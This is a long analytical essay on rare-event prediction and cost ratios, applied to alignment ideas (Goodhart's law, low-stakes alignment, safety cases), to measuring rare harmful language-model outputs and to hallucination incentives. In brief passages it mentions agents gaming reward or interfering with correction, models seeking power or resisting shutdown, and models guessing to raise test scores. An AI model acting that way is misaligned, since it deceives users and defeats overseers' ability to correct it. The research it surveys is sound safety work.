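Internal alignment is therefore close to the better-optimiser test. The terms are easy to confuse because Autor and colleagues also draw their own analogy with "inner" and "outer". Their inner problem is to turn probabilities into outputs that reflect the costs, and their outer problem is to learn the probabilities from the data. For Hubinger and colleagues, the outer problem is to choose the right objective. Autor and colleagues say they do not claim that their classifiers are optimisers.

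Log loss with a separate threshold does not fit the original pair of terms well. The loss contains no cost ratio, so it does not match the programmers' goal, yet minimising it gives every user the probabilities they need. A training loss can be useful without fully stating what people want. *Inner and Outer Alignment Decompose One Hard Problem Into Two Extremely Hard Problems* (2023), from the Center for Human-Compatible AI, describes a broader objection of this kind by Alex Turner. Turner criticised the plan to write a loss that captures very precisely what people want and then make an AI care only about that loss. He argued that each step involves a serious and unnecessary difficulty or an unnecessary assumption. The classifier supports part of his objection, since nobody has to put the costs into its loss, but it is an easy case because one division turns the costs into a threshold.

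### Is this Goodhart's law?

The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to break down when people use them for control. A popular version is that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) define a Goodhart effect as a collapse that optimisation causes in the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy. They describe four ways this can happen.

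*Regressional* Goodhart comes from noise. If a proxy equals the goal plus random error, the cases with the highest proxy values tend to have favourable errors as well as good results. This happens when developers pick the best of many models on a test set with few events, because the winner's score is partly luck. Noise doesn't explain why minimising errors leads to no alarms in the three-group example, because the error counts there are exact expectations.

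*Causal* Goodhart occurs when acting on a proxy changes its link to the goal. Manheim and Garrabrant's example is a developer who builds so many windmills that they alter the wind. In the three-group example, an alarm doesn't change whether the event occurs, but a real warning might. If an alarm leads engineers to repair a machine before it breaks down, the records show a false alarm.

In *adversarial* Goodhart, someone with different aims exploits the measure. Finley could have raised his percentage of correct forecasts by never forecasting a tornado, but a classifier has no aims of its own.

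The remaining variant is *extremal* Goodhart, in which optimisation pushes a system into a region where the usual relationship between proxy and goal no longer holds. It comes closest to describing this case, but whether it applies depends on where the optimisation starts.

Suppose a program starts by raising alarms at random for half of each group, then changes the three alarm rates in whatever direction reduces expected errors fastest. An alarm adds an average of 0.996 errors per case in the lowest group, 0.92 in the middle group and 0.08 in the top group, so the rates fall at speeds proportional to these numbers until each reaches zero.

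| Stage | Alarm rates (lowest, middle, top) | Expected errors | Cost at *r* = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random alarms | 50%, 50%, 50% | 50,000 | 74,500 |
| The lowest group's rate reaches zero | 0%, 4%, 46% | 1,353 | 39,315 |
| The middle group's rate reaches zero | 0%, 0%, 46% | 1,037 | 39,747 |
| No alarms | 0%, 0%, 0% | 1,000 | 50,000 |

The number of errors falls throughout, but the cost to users falls and then rises. At first, most of the alarms the program removes are false alarms in the lowest group, which users are glad to lose. Once those are gone, it can reduce errors only by removing alarms that users want. Removing the last 37 errors adds more than 10,000 to the users' cost.

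In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues (2024) studied this pattern in programs that learn which actions earn the most reward. They generated many small simulated environments, such as grids, trees and random networks of states, and trained programs on proxies that differed from the true reward by varying amounts. In 19.3% of the experiments, the true reward rose at first and then fell as the proxy was optimised more strongly.

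Their explanation is geometric. Each reward points in some direction in the space of possible policies. If the angle between the proxy and the true reward is less than 90°, moving in the proxy's direction at first improves both. But no probability in a policy can fall below zero. When the path reaches that limit, it has to turn and follow the boundary, which may lead away from the true goal. In the three-group example, if we treat each case as a separate situation, the angle between fewer errors and lower costs is about 73°. When the lowest group's alarm rate reaches zero, the path turns and the cost starts to rise.

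Karwowski and colleagues also derived a rule for stopping before any harm occurs. It needs an upper limit on the angle, and it ends training once the proxy improves too slowly for the distance travelled. With the limit set at 73°, the rule would stop the program at the turn, at a cost of 39,315. That is more than 10,000 below the cost of optimising to the end, but still more than twice the cost of the best policy. The rule also stopped early in the original experiments, where it lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment.

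If a model already raises alarms for the upper two groups, dropping either group reduces the errors but raises the cost. Reducing the error rate therefore makes this good policy worse from the start, rather than improving it at first and harming it later. For developers choosing between sensible policies, it is more accurate to say that the error rate uses the wrong cost ratio than to invoke Goodhart's law.

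### Known costs and no gaming

In rare-event prediction, developers can specify how bad each kind of error is, so they can calculate exactly how much they lose by using a proxy and correct the threshold. Early stopping looks poor in comparison because it is meant for people who know only roughly how far their proxy is from their goal. Alignment researchers mostly worry about goals that nobody can state precisely, such as an AI assistant being honest and helpful in every situation. For such goals, there may be no formula that converts a good prediction into a good decision.

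A classifier that never raises an alarm has not found a loophole or deceived an evaluator, and it behaves the same whether or not anyone is watching. Changing its threshold takes one line of code. A capable agent that plans ahead could find ways to earn reward that its designers never considered, and could interfere with attempts to correct it. The ease of fixing a classifier is therefore weak evidence about how easy such an agent would be to fix.

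### When good average performance is enough

In 2021, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposed working on outer alignment in settings he called *low-stakes*, where no small number of decisions matters much. In these settings, people care only about a system's average performance over a long time, and they can keep retraining it on new cases.

Suppose the system makes *T* decisions in all. Let *U*ₜ(*y*) be the expected benefit if it outputs *y* at decision *t* and behaves as intended from then on. Two more quantities describe the setting:

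- *ρ* is an upper limit on the difference that any single decision can make, meaning the largest possible gap between *U*ₜ(*y*) and *U*ₜ(*y*′) for two outputs *y* and *y*′.
- *k* is the delay before retraining takes effect, so that what happens at decision *t* can improve the system by decision *t* + *k*.

The aim is for the total benefit over *T* decisions to fall short of what an aligned system would achieve by at most a constant times *ρk*√*T*. The average shortfall per decision is then at most a constant times *ρk*/√*T*, which shrinks towards zero as *T* grows.

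Christiano argues that the total shortfall is the sum of what the system loses at each decision, because *U*ₜ assumes good behaviour after decision *t*. Known results on learning from a stream of cases show that this sum grows no faster than √*T* when gradient descent minimises a *convex* loss (one that is bowl-shaped, with no false minima). If the inputs change, the system may do badly for a while, but retraining corrects it before the losses add up to much. On this argument, a good enough objective would be most of what developers need.

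The losses of neural networks aren't convex, so the second step is a conjecture for them. Christiano expects a similar bound to hold because poor optimisation should hurt an aligned model about as much as an unaligned one. He adds that any satisfactory alignment method needs an explanation of why the aligned model is not much harder to find, regardless of the bound. Rare events are a problem for his expectation because, as the two-number example showed, finding the model that users want can take much longer than finding one that ignores events.

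Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher then at DeepMind, liked the low-stakes assumption as a way to set aside changes in the inputs temporarily. He doubted at first that it gave an especially clean problem, and suggested assuming instead that the AI is trying to optimise the true reward. Christiano replied that the meaning of "trying" is unclear when a reward can be extended to new situations in several reasonable ways. Shah answered that the reward could assign a value to every possible state of the world, which would leave only one correct extension. Christiano thought this raised further questions, such as what form those states would take. He was also wary of assuming perfect optimisation, because it would hide how much data a method needs.

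Shah pointed out another advantage of the low-stakes assumption, which is that it describes the environment and not the AI system. Christiano agreed and said this might be the main reason he liked it, since a researcher can't satisfy the assumption by imagining a well-behaved AI. This advantage also applies to rare events, because whether people can tolerate a missed tornado depends on tornadoes and towns, and they can judge it before anyone trains a model.

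Both men noted that many low-stakes decisions could still add up to a disaster if people did not understand what the AI was doing.

### How a costly rare event raises the stakes

Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, restate Christiano's condition as *ρk* being small relative to the total value at stake. For rare events, this can be worked out. With one false alarm as the unit of cost, *ρ* = *r* whenever misses cost more than false alarms. Take the total at stake to be the cost of never raising an alarm, which is π*rT* on average, where π is the base rate. Then

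*ρk*/(π*rT*) = *k*/(π*T*).

The cost ratio cancels, and π*T* is the number of events expected over the system's whole period of use. The stakes are low only if that number is much larger than *k*, which means each event must be a small part of the total harm and retraining must be frequent.

The three-group example has 1,000 events. If the model could learn from each case before the next one, *ρk* would be 0.1% of the total at stake. If developers retrained it only every 10,000 cases, *ρk* would be ten times the total, and the bound would be uninformative. The bound is too pessimistic here because it allows for a miss at every decision, while only about 100 of the 10,000 cases would be events. But the problem is real when events are extremely rare. At one event per million cases, 100,000 cases contain 0.1 events on average, and there is a 90% chance that they contain none. A single miss would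 then do ten times the harm expected over the whole period.

More data helps slowly. If the unknown constant and *k* are both 1, the bound falls below the total at stake only when the number of cases, *T*, exceeds 1/π², where π is the base rate. That takes 10,000 cases when π is 1% and a trillion when it is one in a million, by which point about a million events would have occurred.

Buhl and colleagues sketch a safety case for letting an AI agent do research in a data centre with no outside connection, which its developers reset after a fixed period such as 12 hours. The case must establish that the agent makes mistakes in no more than a small share of its outputs, and that retraining keeps this share small. It must also establish the low-stakes condition, meaning that this many mistakes could not cause an unacceptable outcome even if each were as harmful as possible. A low error rate is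 not enough on its own, because a model that never raises an alarm can have one and still miss every rare event.

According to Buhl and colleagues, retraining during use no longer supports the argument when a few errors can do great harm. Developers would then need assurance before deployment that the system will not behave worse in use, which is much harder to provide.

### Events that nobody can afford once

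Average performance can still be the right goal when missed events cost far more than false alarms. An insurer that pays for thousands of house fires a year can treat each one as part of an average. Averages are a poor guide when one event could ruin the people who bear the loss, because they wouldn't be around to benefit from later improvements.

In *Learning with catastrophes*, Christiano (2016) considers events so bad that people are unwilling to let them happen even once, such as a self-driving car speeding through a residential area and hitting a pedestrian. He judges a system separately on its chance of causing a catastrophe and its reward if it causes none. This prevents a high reward from offsetting a high chance of catastrophe, as it could in a single average.

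Christiano assumes that a judge can recognise catastrophic behaviour in invented situations as well as real ones. Developers could therefore search for situations in which the system fails and train it on those before it is used. This provably works with unlimited searching, but the number of possible situations grows exponentially. In practice, he suggests training a second AI to find the failures, though he thinks this would not be enough on its own.

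The method also assumes that some policy never leads to a catastrophe. In the three-group example, the only policy that never misses an event is to raise an alarm for every case, because even the lowest group contains some events. Treating a miss as infinitely bad would therefore make the model useless. Christiano avoids part of this difficulty by counting an outcome as catastrophic only if the system made a terrible decision in a situation that people could reasonably expect it to handle. A forecaster who gives a tornado a 0.2% chance may have made no mistake, even if it then strikes. Searching for failures in advance is more promising when the rare event is the system's own action, because developers can then produce examples without waiting for them to occur.

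## Rare harmful outputs of language models

Developers may test a language model on a few thousand queries before release, and users may then send it billions. Suppose the model gives a harmful answer to one query in a million. A test of 1,000 queries would have about a one in a thousand chance of revealing this, but a billion queries would produce about 1,000 harmful answers. The rare event here is the model's own output, and its probability is too low for ordinary testing to measure. Someone has to estimate that probability before anyone can weigh the harm.

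### What a clean test rules out

If a behaviour has probability *p*, the chance that *n* independent queries all miss it is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. This falls below 5% only when *p* is above about 3/*n*. So 1,000 harmless answers rule out rates above about 0.3% with 95% confidence, but a rate of 0.3% would still produce 3 million harmful answers in a billion. Seeing a one-in-a-million behaviour at least once with 95% probability takes about 3 million queries.

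A model can also have a low average training loss and still fail on rare dangerous requests. If one training case in a million shows how to respond to a dangerous request, and the model gives the right response a probability of one in a million, that case has a log loss of about 14 but adds only 0.000014 to the average. The low-stakes argument from the last section also doesn't apply when a single bad answer can do serious harm.

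Language models usually pick their words partly at random, so the same query can, on rare occasions, produce a harmful answer. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave 313 harmful requests to five open models trained to refuse such requests. They first recorded the answer each model gave when it always chose the most likely next word, then drew 10,000 random answers to each request.

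| Model | Requests with a harmful answer, single most likely answer | At least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Two models tie in the first column but differ by ten points in the second. A test with one answer per request would not show that difference.

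### Making the event more common

Drawing 10,000 answers to every query takes a lot of computation, and it still isn't enough to measure the rarest harms. Angell and colleagues use *importance sampling* instead. They draw answers from an altered copy of the model that gives harmful answers more often, then weight each harmful answer by the original model's probability of producing it divided by the copy's. Suppose 50 of 500 answers from the copy are harmful, and the original model was 1,000 times less likely than the copy to produce each of them. Those 50 count as 0.05 harmful answers in 500, so the estimate is one in 10,000. If the 500 answers had come from the original model, there would be a 95% chance that none were harmful.

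In the paper's tests, the method matched estimates from 10,000 ordinary samples while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples. But those ordinary estimates are themselves rough. At a rate of one in a thousand, 10,000 samples contain about ten harmful answers, and the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.05% to 0.18%. The comparison also left out queries for which the 10,000 samples contained no harmful answers, so it can't confirm the paper's smallest estimates, one of which is five in a trillion.

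Another model judges which answers are harmful, and Angell and colleagues list its mistakes as a source of error. Those mistakes matter more when the harm is rarer. If the judge wrongly flagged one in 10,000 harmless answers, it would produce 100 false flags for every real case of a harm that occurs once in a million answers.

The wording of a request matters even more. Angell and colleagues had another model paraphrase 309 of the requests 25 times each, without trying to make them more likely to produce harmful output. For one request to Phi-4, the estimated probability of harm rose from about one in a million to 19% under the worst paraphrase. So an accurate estimate for one wording is a poor guide to what will happen when thousands of people make the same request in their own words.

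### Extrapolating from the worst queries

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, account for this variation between queries. They estimate each test query's probability of producing the unwanted behaviour, even if the behaviour never appears in the test. They then use the highest of these probabilities to forecast how likely the worst query in a much larger set is to produce it.

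Let *Q*(*n*) be the probability of a harmful output that only one query in *n* exceeds. The method assumes that −ln *Q*(*n*) shrinks by the same factor every time *n* grows tenfold. Suppose one test query in 100 has a probability above two in a billion, and one in 1,000 has a probability above one in 22,000. Then −ln *Q* has halved, from 20 to 10. If it keeps halving, it will be 5 at *n* = 10,000 and 2.5 at *n* = 100,000, so one query in 10,000 will have a probability above 0.7%, and one in 100,000 will have a probability above 8%. Queries with probabilities this high may well turn up in use, although no test query came close.

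The assumption comes from extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest values in a sample. It holds for the tails of many distributions, but not all. Jones and colleagues fit the line to the ten highest probabilities in the test, so a few unusual queries can change its slope.

The main experiments covered requests for dangerous information and used tests of 100 to 1,000 queries to make forecasts for 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast for the worst query was within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time, and 86% of the time for forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000. But the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 50. If that average and the 72% describe the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been wrong by a factor of 3,000 or more on average (geometric mean). A simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the test queries did worse, with an average error of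 2.4 orders of magnitude. Its forecasts were too low 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the extrapolation.

Forecasts were more accurate for multiple-choice questions about whether a model would seek power or resist being shut down. When the unwanted choice had not exceeded a probability of 0.5 on any test query, the forecast probability for the worst query was off by an average of 0.14.

Most of the misuse forecasts concerned the probability of one specific harmful text, which is easy to calculate but excludes other wordings of the same content. Importance sampling can supply a better input, and Angell and colleagues used it to predict the worst risk among held-out paraphrases. But they split the paraphrases at random, so most requests probably had paraphrases in both sets. Jones and colleagues did not test forecasts when the kind of query changes between testing and use. Their largest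 forecasts covered sets about a thousand times the size of the test, whereas going from 1,000 queries to a billion would be a millionfold increase.

### Reaching a rare event in steps

Outside researchers usually can't see the weights or internal probabilities of a commercial model. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) presents RareTrap, a method that needs only the model's responses. RareTrap splits one very small probability into several larger ones.

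One of their tests asked how often Claude Sonnet 4.6 would write at least 6,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) in response to a short random prompt. They began with 1,000 prompts and kept the 10% with the longest responses, all above 492 tokens. They then made random changes to those prompts and accepted a change only if the response stayed above that length. The longest 10% of the new responses exceeded 1,022 tokens, and the longest 10% in the next round exceeded 2,243. In the final round about 23% reached 6,000, so the estimate is

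0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.233 = 0.000233, or about one in 4,300.

This took 3,700 responses. With that many ordinary samples, the expected number of such long responses would be 0.86.

Eshra and colleagues compared the method with plain sampling in four settings, and the average of five runs fell within the 95% interval in all four. They make no claim about accuracy for much rarer events.

RareTrap has so far measured runaway length and repetition, not harmful content. Both come in degrees, so the method can tell which ordinary responses are closer to the extreme. It couldn't do this for a harm that has no milder version. The prompts are also strings of tokens that a second, smaller model helps generate, and they don't resemble what people type. Changing the second model changed the estimates by a factor of up to about 60. For one Nemotron model, the share of runaway responses was 54.5% with one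 set of prompts and 0.9% with another. Eshra and colleagues therefore present their results as a way to compare models on the same prompts, not as rates to expect in use.

### Charging more for an underestimate

All these estimates can be wrong by large factors. An estimate that is ten times too low may lead developers to release a dangerous model, while one that is ten times too high may lead them to run some unnecessary checks. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) proposes a score that lets people choose how much more heavily to penalize underestimates than overestimates.

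Like other proper scoring rules, it adds up the losses of users with different thresholds *c*. If the true probability is *q* and the estimate is *p*, users with thresholds between the two make the wrong decision, and each loses the distance between *c* and *q*. The score weights these users by *c*^(−α):

penalty = ∫ (*c* − *q*) *c*^(−α) d*c*, from *q* to *p*.

A larger α puts more weight on thresholds near zero, which only underestimates reach. To compare the two errors, take an overestimate and an underestimate by the same factor *m* and measure thresholds in multiples of *q*. Apart from a shared factor, the penalties are

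overestimate: ∫₁ᵐ (*u* − 1) *u*^(−α) d*u*

underestimate: ∫₁ᵐ (*u* − 1) *u*^(α−3) d*u*.

They are equal when −α = α − 3, so α = 1.5 is the symmetric setting. The next table gives the penalty for an underestimate divided by the penalty for an overestimate by the same factor.

| α | Twofold error | Tenfold error | Hundredfold error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (Brier score) | 0.25 | 0.01 | 0.0001 |
| 1 (log loss, for small probabilities) | 0.63 | 0.21 | 0.04 |
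| 1.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 (Itakura–Saito loss) | 1.6 | 4.8 | 26 |
| 3 | 4 | 100 | 10,000 |

The first two rows show how common loss functions can mislead when used to judge estimates of rare harms. The Brier score penalizes overestimating a tiny risk tenfold 100 times as heavily as underestimating it tenfold. Log loss also penalizes the overestimate more, but by a smaller factor.

Parulekar and Liu multiply each penalty in the score by *q*^(α−2), so that a tenfold error counts the same whether the probability is one in a million or one in a billion. They also add a tiny constant to *c* in the weight, which keeps the penalty finite when an estimate is exactly zero. They suggest α between 1.7 and 2.2 for ordinary product oversight and between 3 and 6 for audits of catastrophic risks.

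They used the score to compare methods for estimating how often a small model's top prediction would be a particular token, for tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Their method, GA-AMLS, approaches the event in steps, much as RareTrap does, but works on the model's internal activations. The best competing method, QLD, recombines parts of observed activations as if they were independent and tends to overestimate the frequency.

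At α = 1.5, GA-AMLS had the lower penalty in models with one and four layers and roughly tied with QLD in a two-layer model. At α = 2, QLD had the lower penalty. The estimates were the same in both comparisons, so the reversal came entirely from the heavier penalty on underestimates and doesn't prove that QLD had better information. Scaling up every GA-AMLS estimate by a constant would give it some of the same protection against underestimates, although its errors also vary more from token to token.

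The choice of α also affects what an uncertain forecaster should report. Suppose the evidence leaves two rates equally likely, 1,000 harmful outputs per billion and 10 per billion, so the expected number is 505. With the *q*^(α−2) adjustment included, the report that minimises the expected penalty is 100 at α = 1.5, 505 at α = 2 and 990 at α = 3. The setting that treats errors in both directions alike, α = 1.5, therefore favours a report well below the expected number of harmful outputs. Someone who wants to know how many harmful outputs to prepare for should use α = 2, because the best report is then the expected number.

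The experiments were much simpler than real cases of harmful output. They covered only transformers with one to four layers, single tokens and random inputs. The "true" rates are themselves estimates from about 4.3 billion samples, in which a one-in-a-billion event would appear only about four times.

### When "I don't know" scores zero

A confident wrong answer is a much more common failure than the harms above, but the usual grading doesn't account for the harm it causes. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) point out in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that most tests of language models award one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". If an answer has probability *p* of being right, giving it earns *p* points on average and abstaining earns none, so guessing scores higher however small *p* is. For example, a model that names a random date as a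 stranger's birthday scores 1/365 on average.

Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks. Nine graded answers strictly as right or wrong and gave no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, could give partial credit for abstaining, though possibly less than for a fair answer containing a false claim.

The remedy is to charge for wrong answers. With a penalty of λ points, answering earns *p* − λ(1 − *p*) on average, which is positive when *p* > λ/(1 + λ). To make answering worthwhile only above a confidence of *t*, set λ/(1 + λ) equal to *t*, which gives

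λ = *t*/(1 − *t*).

The penalty for a wrong answer is 1 point for *t* = 50%, 3 points for 75% and 9 points for 90%. (Kalai and colleagues print 2 for 75%, but a 2-point penalty would make answering worthwhile above 67% confidence.) *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) uses the same rule on another scale, with 1 − *t* points for a right answer, −*t* for a wrong one and zero for abstaining.

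This is the alarm threshold from the earlier sections, with a wrong answer as the event, abstaining as the alarm and λ as the cost ratio. Ordinary grading sets λ to zero, so abstaining is never worthwhile.

Kalai and colleagues want existing benchmarks to state *t* in the instructions for each question. They concede that the ideal penalty would depend on how much a mistake harms particular users, which they consider impractical to build into a general test. Stating *t* would therefore make the penalty for an error explicit, but that penalty might not match the harm.

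*Why Language Models Hallucinate* shows that guessing raises scores. It doesn't measure how much of the guessing in today's models comes from developers trying to raise those scores, and Vempala called the work "entirely theoretical" in a talk on the paper. The paper gives another cause, which would operate even without tests. Some facts follow no pattern, and a model that has learned the statistics of language should get a share of them wrong that corresponds to the share appearing only once in the training text.

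### Whether models follow a stated penalty

The proposal works only if a model can estimate its chance of being right and compare it with *t*. Kalai and his co-authors tested four leading models for the published version of the paper, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026). The models abstained more often as *t* rose, but at thresholds of 75% and 90%, all four scored worse than a model that always abstains.

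In *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, Moon (2026) looked for the reason by testing 12 versions of four smaller open models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters. With *t* stated as 75%, the models abstained on 20% of trivia questions. Adding a line that told them to reply only with an answer or "I abstain" raised this to 91%. But with that line included, raising *t* from 50% to 90% lowered the abstention rate slightly, by less than one percentage point, when it should have increased it, so the models were responding to the wording of the prompt rather than to the value of *t*.

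The models' poor estimates of their own accuracy can't be the whole explanation. Moon also told the models the probability that their answer was correct and asked whether to give that answer. On a scale from 0 (the threshold had no effect) to 1 (the models followed it exactly), they averaged 0.04. Two larger models, Qwen3-14B and Phi-4, scored 0.46 and 0.31 on a smaller version of this test. But their abstention rates on their own answers still rose by only about three percentage points as *t* went from 50% to 90%.

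*Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) also found that models kept answering as the stated penalty for wrong answers grew, and their scores on hard questions fell far below zero. Their stated confidence hardly changed, so the information was still available, but the penalty did not affect whether they answered. By contrast, *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) reports that internal confidence affects when models abstain. According to Moon, the large models in that study abstained more as the threshold rose, but not at the right point, with GPT-4o declining 47% of questions at a threshold of 10%.

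Training can help, though not reliably. Moon trained one model to apply thresholds of 50% and 90%, then tested it at others. The model answered 17% of questions at a threshold of 30% and 31% at 50%, although the stricter threshold should have led to fewer answers. At 75%, asking it to keep replies short raised the share of questions it answered from 1% to more than 90%. A second model trained the same way did better at 75%, a threshold not used in its training, than it would have by always abstaining. Moon also cites *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) for evidence that training a model on a single fixed penalty can work better than applying a threshold afterwards when the penalty is high.

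Ordinary software can instead make the decision, as with any other classifier. Moon had each model answer every question, then asked it separately whether its answer was correct. Moon recalibrated the resulting probability on questions with known answers and compared it with *t*. At a threshold of 50%, this method earned 0.067 points more per question than telling the models they could abstain. At 75%, the difference was too small to be sure of. When Moon recalibrated on one set of trivia questions and applied the result to another with more obscure subjects, the system did worse at 75% than one that never answered.

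## Checking a stated goal against the training loss

A developer can use a list of past predictions and outcomes, and some arithmetic, to check whether a model serves its users' goal. The checks are best done in order because each uses the previous one's result. The example is again the three-group model, which gives 90,000 cases a probability of 0.2%, 9,000 a probability of 4% and 1,000 a probability of 46%. For its users, a miss is 50 times as bad as a false alarm.

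### Write the goal as a cost ratio

A goal such as "catch as many events as possible without too many false alarms" can't be checked because it sets no limit on false alarms. One way to set a limit is to ask users how many alarms they would accept to catch one event. Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019), in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, imagine a doctor who would do at most 10 biopsies to find one dangerous prostate cancer. Nine of the ten are needless, so the doctor considers a missed cancer nine times as bad as a needless biopsy. The cost ratio *r* is one less than the most alarms a user would accept per event caught, so *r* = 50 corresponds to 51 alarms.

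Another way to set *r* is to work from what an alarm achieves. In a second example from Vickers and colleagues, a drug lowers the risk of a heart attack by a tenth and gives 1% of patients a side effect as serious as a heart attack. Treatment breaks even at a risk of 10%, since a tenth of that is 1%, so *r* is 9. If the drug lowered the risk by a fifth, the threshold would fall to 5% and *r* would rise to 19, although a heart attack would be no worse than before. The harm that counts against a miss is only what an alarm would have prevented, so people who judge *r* by how terrible the event is will set it too high whenever the available action doesn't help much.

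Users often disagree about *r*, and a range then reflects their views better than a single figure. For prostate biopsies, Vickers and colleagues consider thresholds only up to 20%, because they think nobody could reasonably demand a higher risk before accepting a biopsy, so *r* is at least 4. In the three-group example, the best policy is the same for every ratio from 24 to 499, so users who can only say "somewhere between 25 and 100" don't need to narrow the range to choose a policy.

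### Ask whether the costs stay the same

A cost ratio that holds for one alarm may not hold for many, because staff may ignore some of them. Suppose staff act on every alarm when the three-group model raises 1,000, for the top group only, but on just half when it raises 10,000, for the upper two groups. Suppose too that an ignored alarm wastes as much time as one that staff follow up. Half of the larger policy's 820 correct alarms then do no good, and its cost rises from 18,180 to 38,680, compared with 27,540 for raising alarms only for the top group. The larger policy has the lower cost only if staff act on more than 77% of its alarms, so it is worth finding out whether they would before lowering the threshold.

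Limited staff have a similar effect. In *Assessing the net benefit of machine learning models*, Singh, Shah and Vickers calculate how much of a model's benefit remains when, for example, only three intensive-care beds are free. In *A framework for making predictive models useful in practice*, Jung, Kashyap and colleagues (2020) study how a hospital's way of delivering care changes the benefit of a model that prompts staff to plan care with patients who may die within a year. The cost estimate should include such limits from the start.

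The cost of a false alarm also depends on what people do about it. Rechecking a patient's chart takes a few minutes, while a needless operation can injure someone. If the same alarm leads to a chart review in one department and to treatment in another, the departments have different cost ratios and shouldn't share a threshold.

### Recover the ratio that the system implies

Any system that turns a probability into an alarm already has a cost ratio, whether or not anybody chose it. A threshold *t* implies

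*r* = (1 − *t*)/*t*.

Raising an alarm at 20% therefore implies that a miss is four times as bad as a false alarm. At that threshold, the three-group model raises alarms only for the top group, so the total cost for users with *r* = 50 is 27,540 instead of 18,180. If the developer trained the model with events weighted by *w*, the implied ratio is *w* times as large.

Many systems produce a score from 0 to 100 that isn't a probability. For these, the developer can look up how often the event occurred among cases just above the alarm threshold and use that share as *t*. Reports usually give precision, the share of all alarms that are correct, but using it as *t* makes the implied ratio look too small. The alarms for the upper two groups have a precision of 8.2%, or about 11 false alarms per hit. But the alarms least likely to be correct are for cases at 4%, which produce 24 false alarms per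 hit, and only someone with a cost ratio of at least 24 would want those alarms.

### Compare the model with no model

A model should beat two policies that need no model: never raising an alarm and always raising one. Net benefit puts all three on one scale. It is the share of cases that are hits minus 1/*r* times the share that are false alarms, so at *r* = 50, 50 false alarms cancel one hit. The three-group model has 820 hits and 9,180 false alarms in 100,000 cases, which gives 0.0082 − 0.0918/50 = 0.0064. Never raising an alarm gives 0, and always raising one gives −0.0098. The model is as useful as one that catches 6.4 events in every 1,000 cases with no false alarms.

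Net benefit and operational cost rank policies identically at a given cost ratio. Net benefit is easier to interpret because a value of zero always means "no better than doing nothing", whereas an operational cost of 18,180 has to be compared with the cost of doing nothing.

A decision curve plots a model's net benefit against the threshold. The next table gives some points on the curves for the three-group model and the two cruder models from earlier sections, one of which merges the lower two groups and the other the upper two.

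| Threshold | *r* | All three groups | Lower two merged | Upper two merged | Always alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 999 | 0.0090 | 0.0090 | 0.0090 | 0.0090 |
| 1% | 99 | 0.0073 | 0.0045 | 0.0073 | 0 |
| 2% | 50 | 0.0064 | 0.0045 | 0.0064 | −0.0098 |
| 5% | 19 | 0.0043 | 0.0043 | 0.0034 | −0.042 |
| 20% | 4 | 0.0033 | 0.0033 | 0 | −0.24 |
| 50% | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.98 |

On a decision curve, the best model is the one whose line is highest over the range of thresholds that users consider reasonable. At a threshold of 0.1%, none of the models is useful, because raising an alarm for everyone does just as well. At 50%, none of them raises an alarm. The full model is at least as good as the two cruder models at every threshold, but the ranking of those two reverses at 4%.

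Each model's curve falls from left to right because false alarms count for more as the threshold rises. Some researchers have picked a threshold from the part of the curve where their model does best, which Vickers and colleagues call a fundamental misunderstanding. This amounts to choosing the users to suit the model. The threshold has to be set first, based on how much worse a missed event is than a false alarm.

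The range of thresholds also matters. *Integrating Clinical Priorities into the Technical Validation of Machine Learning Classifiers* draws its curves for opioid-misuse screening over thresholds from 5% to 50%. A 50% threshold is right only for a clinician who considers a missed patient no worse than a needless intervention.

Net benefit also falls when a model ranks cases well but gives them the wrong probabilities, as the overconfident version of the three-group model did. Vickers and colleagues cite a real prostate cancer model that was worse than simply biopsying every man at elevated risk, because the model underestimated the risk.

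### Look for reversals between loss and cost

The next check is to rank all the candidate models by training loss and again by operational cost. If the rankings agree, the loss is safe to use for choosing among these particular models. In the example, they disagree. The crude model that merges the lower groups has a better log loss than the other crude model but a higher cost at *r* = 50.

A reversal means developers should choose the model by cost. It doesn't yet mean they should change the training loss, because the full three-group model has both the lowest log loss and the lowest cost, and training a flexible enough model on log loss would produce it.

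Developers who would rather report a percentage can use the weighted accuracy that Lombardo and colleagues define, which is 1 minus the cost divided by the worst possible cost. In their example, 20 of 100 cases are events and a miss costs nine times as much as a false alarm. A classifier that never raises an alarm has an accuracy of 80% but a weighted accuracy of about 31%. One that catches 15 events and raises 30 false alarms has an accuracy of 65% and a weighted accuracy of about 71%. At *r* = 50, the three-group model has a weighted accuracy of 87.8%, compared with 66.4% for never raising an alarm, though the latter has the higher plain accuracy.

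### Inspect each class separately

The log loss on events alone shows whether the model has learned anything about them. Always predicting the base rate of 1% gives 4.6, and the exact three-group model gives 2.6. Both merged models have a loss of 3.17 on events, so this check shows that each has lost something, but only the cost shows which one has lost the distinction that the user needs.

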